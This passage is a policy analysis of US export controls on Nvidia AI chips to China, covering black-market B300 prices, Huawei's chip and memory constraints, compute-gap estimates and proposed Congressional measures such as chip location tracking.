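Buyers who cannot afford Nvidia's servers may turn to Huawei and stop depending on American technology. Semafor reported that some of China's largest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested that the chips perform very well. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that reached a similar conclusion about China's wider tech supply chain. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that foreign competitors can take the business that US suppliers lose.

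However, Beijing was pushing companies towards domestic chips well before the B300 became so expensive. In September 2025, Chinese regulators barred the largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China*. The ban covered the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US rules. Several companies had already started testing the card and had to stop.

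Huawei is also so short of chips that it postponed selling them abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A buyer who gives up on the B300 and orders from Huawei instead makes the queue longer but doesn't increase the number of chips Huawei can sell.

Memory is one of Huawei's main constraints. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's domestic supply in 2028, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's computing output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Separate controls on memory and chipmaking equipment help maintain this gap, and would do so even if smuggled B300s were cheap.

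The worry about self-reliance is better founded for software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. But each developer who fixes those bugs and publishes the results, as DeepSeek has, makes it easier for the next company to switch, and the improvement remains even if Nvidia's prices later fall. Over several years, a high black-market price could therefore weaken the dependence that makes export controls effective.

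### Cheap power and weaker chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has a different objection. According to Semafor, he argues that China has so much green energy that its AI firms could get by with a larger number of less efficient chips. *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment*, by the Substack writer leonliao, argues that Huawei does not need to match Nvidia chip for chip if it can link enough weaker chips into one large system. Huawei is building such systems, and Shilov reports clusters of 15,488 chips that scale to 120,000 petaFLOPS. If that figure is for four-bit arithmetic, one cluster has about the same peak speed as 1,100 B300 servers combined.

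Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia offers a way to test the argument. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images. They used the amount of heat the units could remove to work out how much power the computers could draw, and estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

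Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power for this equipment at 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A B300 server needs about 0.7 kilowatts for the same computing. The Horinger figure may include networking and other equipment, but the Huawei chips clearly use far more electricity.

Huang is right that China can afford the extra electricity. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, it costs about 0.8 yuan an hour, while renting an H100 in China cost about 13 yuan an hour in August. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity. To match it with the same equipment, Huawei would need 2.4 gigawatts, less than 1% of the 429 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2024, according to City Journal.

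But Huawei would also need about 1.5 million Ascend 910C chips, and Cottier and Bye estimate that it had sold only 907,000 to all its customers by the end of March 2026. Newer Ascend chips are faster, so fewer would be needed, but Huawei is short of those too. Abundant power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but it doesn't increase their supply. City Journal uses the same facts to argue for export controls, since chips are the one ingredient of AI in which China is clearly behind.

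### How far behind China is in computing

Comparing two sites could mislead if China had many medium-sized data centres and the United States had a few giant ones. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about an eighth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

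Estimates of chip production also show a large gap, though they differ about its size. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by Feith, estimates that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. This gap, 43 to 111 times, is larger partly because the American figure is not limited to Nvidia.

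Chinese firms have more computing than Huawei makes, because they also import chips and use rented chips abroad. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December 2026, compares all the computing available to them with the computing installed in the United States. It models two policies. Under the first, President Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. Under the second, Washington restricts remote access, cracks down on smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

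| US computing as a multiple of China's | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on remote access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap from six to 12. By 2030, Chinese production matters as much as US policy. If production grows quickly, strict enforcement leaves a gap of five, the same as a deal with slow growth. The estimate covers smuggling, rentals and licences together, so it does not show how much a smuggling crackdown could achieve alone.

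### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The gap between the two countries' AI models is much smaller than one might expect from these numbers. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind the best American ones, which lead on most benchmarks, including those for mathematics, coding and long autonomous tasks.

Heim's explanation is that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with a sixth of the computing power can still give one project all the chips it needs. Will DePue's estimates imply that each of the Chinese models he examined could have been trained on 3,000 Blackwell GPUs or fewer. The shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve. DeepSeek's warning that it could not serve V4 fast enough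 fits this explanation. Comparing the best models is therefore a poor way to measure the harm export controls do.

Brookings points out that money is also a constraint. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital costs in 2025 alone. If Alibaba spread its investment evenly, it would spend less than a quarter as much per year, so it would have much less computing power than Microsoft even at American prices. The higher prices in China widen that gap.

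#### Distillation and efficiency

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer skip some of the expensive work of discovering what to teach it. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models* summarises a paper arguing that Chinese developers rely on distillation and on evading export controls to keep up. Distillation mainly requires access to the stronger model, which depends on that model's owner rather than on server prices in China. If distillation explains much of Chinese developers' progress, American companies could slow Chinese AI more by protecting their models than US officials could by doubling the price of a B300.

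Developers can also redesign a model to suit the chips they have. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's discussion of Huang's argument wrote that Chinese engineers add more Ascend chips and also rebuild their models around the chips' slow memory. A shortage gives them a strong reason to do this, so a high price may encourage some of the efficiency gains that later reduce the harm it does. But American developers can copy the methods that Chinese companies publish and apply them to more hardware.

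#### Computing outside China

The Shenzhen price also does not cover chips that Chinese firms use in other countries. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad while the rules for foreign subsidiaries were unclear, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. The May 2026 guidance did not require data centres to switch these chips off, so they would keep running even if smuggling stopped completely.

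Some Chinese models do not need Chinese-controlled chips once they have been trained. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Anyone can download many of these models and run them on legally obtained Nvidia hardware. A price of 20 million yuan for a B300 server makes it harder for a Chinese company to serve its own customers, but it has no direct effect on an American or Brazilian company that uses the same model.

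### What Nvidia and Beijing want

Nvidia wants to sell to China. Huang told investors in August 2025 that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to the company that year if Nvidia could offer competitive products, and could grow by 50% a year, according to Axios. According to Rhodium, his side of the debate argues that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, but the argument could still be right.

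Nvidia's account of smuggling has changed. In October 2026 it was calling the trade "a drop in the bucket". At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang, who had resigned in November but was back as chief executive, said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

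Beijing objects to the controls but is also trying to do without the chips. Chinese officials have for years accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies. According to the *Financial Times* report that Axios cites, Beijing turns away even the chips that Washington allows partly because it believes domestic processors are now at least as good as the weakened versions Nvidia may sell in China.

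The Chinese government and Chinese AI companies therefore have different interests in the price. An expensive B300 raises developers' costs, but it also makes Huawei's chips more attractive, which suits the government's industrial policy. This may be why Beijing has blocked large lawful imports while leaving the black market mostly alone. This lets leading developers get some of the best chips while preventing Nvidia from winning back the mass market. If this is Beijing's policy, the price could stay high even if Washington relaxed its controls.

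### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress was close to passing tighter controls. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed, which *Politico*, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called a "significant endorsement". The bills were not yet law on 4 December.

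The AI Overwatch Act would ban the sale of Blackwell-quality chips to China for at least 18 months. Its sponsor, the Republican senator Jim Banks, got it into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). US officials already refuse licences for the B300, so the ban should have little effect on the chip's price. The act also targets remote access to chips abroad, which could send more Chinese firms to the black market and raise the price.

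The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. It would have almost no immediate effect on smuggling, but over several years it could keep B300 prices higher than they would otherwise be by limiting the supply of Chinese alternatives.

#### Location checks

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is the bill most directly aimed at smuggling. It would have the Commerce Department require some way of tracking advanced chips after export. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods: inspections of data centres, written assurances from companies, and signals from the chips.

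To check a chip's location, a trusted computer would send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a computer in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for a reply from a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer.

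A smuggler can also disconnect the chip. The lost connection would not show where the chip had gone, but it would give investigators a reason to visit the first buyer soon after the sale instead of a year or two later. The other two methods, inspections and signed assurances, are much easier to evade. Smugglers have already deceived inspectors with dummy servers, and a company willing to forge a customer's name will also sign a false assurance. The act's effect therefore depends heavily on which method the Commerce Department chooses.

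The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not confirm his account. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits, according to Faisal. The announcement makes it difficult to argue that tracking is impossible.

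Reliable checks would raise the price of newly smuggled servers by making intermediaries more likely to get caught. Servers already in China that lack such checks would also become more valuable.

#### More staff and rewards for informants

American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* calls for more enforcement money at BIS and says smuggling profits far exceed the agency's budget. The November quotes support this. At a margin of about $2.45 million per server, the profit on 50 servers equals the $122 million that BIS has for enforcement in 2026.

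More agents could inspect more warehouses and follow more leads, which would raise sellers' risk and therefore the price. They would achieve less if senior officials stopped them from using what they found. Rhodium cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and then delayed blacklisting the company for months.

American Compass also proposes secure channels for reporting violations. The government could go further and pay informants. Smuggling requires the silence of many people, some of whom earn little from it. If informants received 10% of any fine, a warehouse worker whose report led to a $100 million fine would get $10 million, far more than a smuggler would normally pay for his silence. Smugglers would have to pay their helpers more or use fewer of them, and either would raise the black-market price. But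 Kessler says his staff already have more leads than they can handle, so without extra agents, rewards might mostly bring in tips that no one investigates.

#### Licensed sales of weaker chips

Washington could also undercut smugglers by letting Nvidia sell weaker chips legally. A buyer who can get an H200 with a warranty has less reason to pay 20 million yuan for a B300 without one. The return of the H20 seems to have had this effect in July 2025.

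Lawful sales could, however, provide far more computing power than the smuggling they replace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s would also be about 4.5 times Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Licensing sales on that scale might put smugglers out of business but still defeat the purpose of the controls. The idea remains untested because the H200 trade has stalled.

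### Why a fall in price could mean success or failure

If B300 prices fell sharply in 2027, supporters and critics of export controls could both cite the fall as evidence for their view, but whether it supported either view would depend on why prices fell.

| Cause | B300 price | Computing available in China |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement cuts supply | Rises | Falls |
| Demand grows and smugglers partly keep up | Rises | Rises |
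| Smugglers find new routes | Falls | Rises |
| Washington licenses weaker chips and Beijing admits them | Falls | Rises |
| Huawei produces many more good chips | Falls | Rises |
| Buyers become afraid to own smuggled servers | Falls | Falls |

A fall in price would usually suggest that the controls are working less well, because most of the likely causes give Chinese firms more computing. The exception is a fall that happens because buyers are willing to pay less, which fear of US sanctions could cause. But Chinese firms have found a way around the sanctions risk by renting servers from the operators who own them.

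Technology could make buyers more cautious than sanctions have. The Chip Security Act would reportedly only track chips. But if Nvidia designed future servers to stop working unless regular checks confirmed that they were in a permitted country, and smugglers could not defeat this lock, a stolen or diverted server would sell in Shenzhen for little more than the value of its spare parts. Hardly anyone would then bother to smuggle one.
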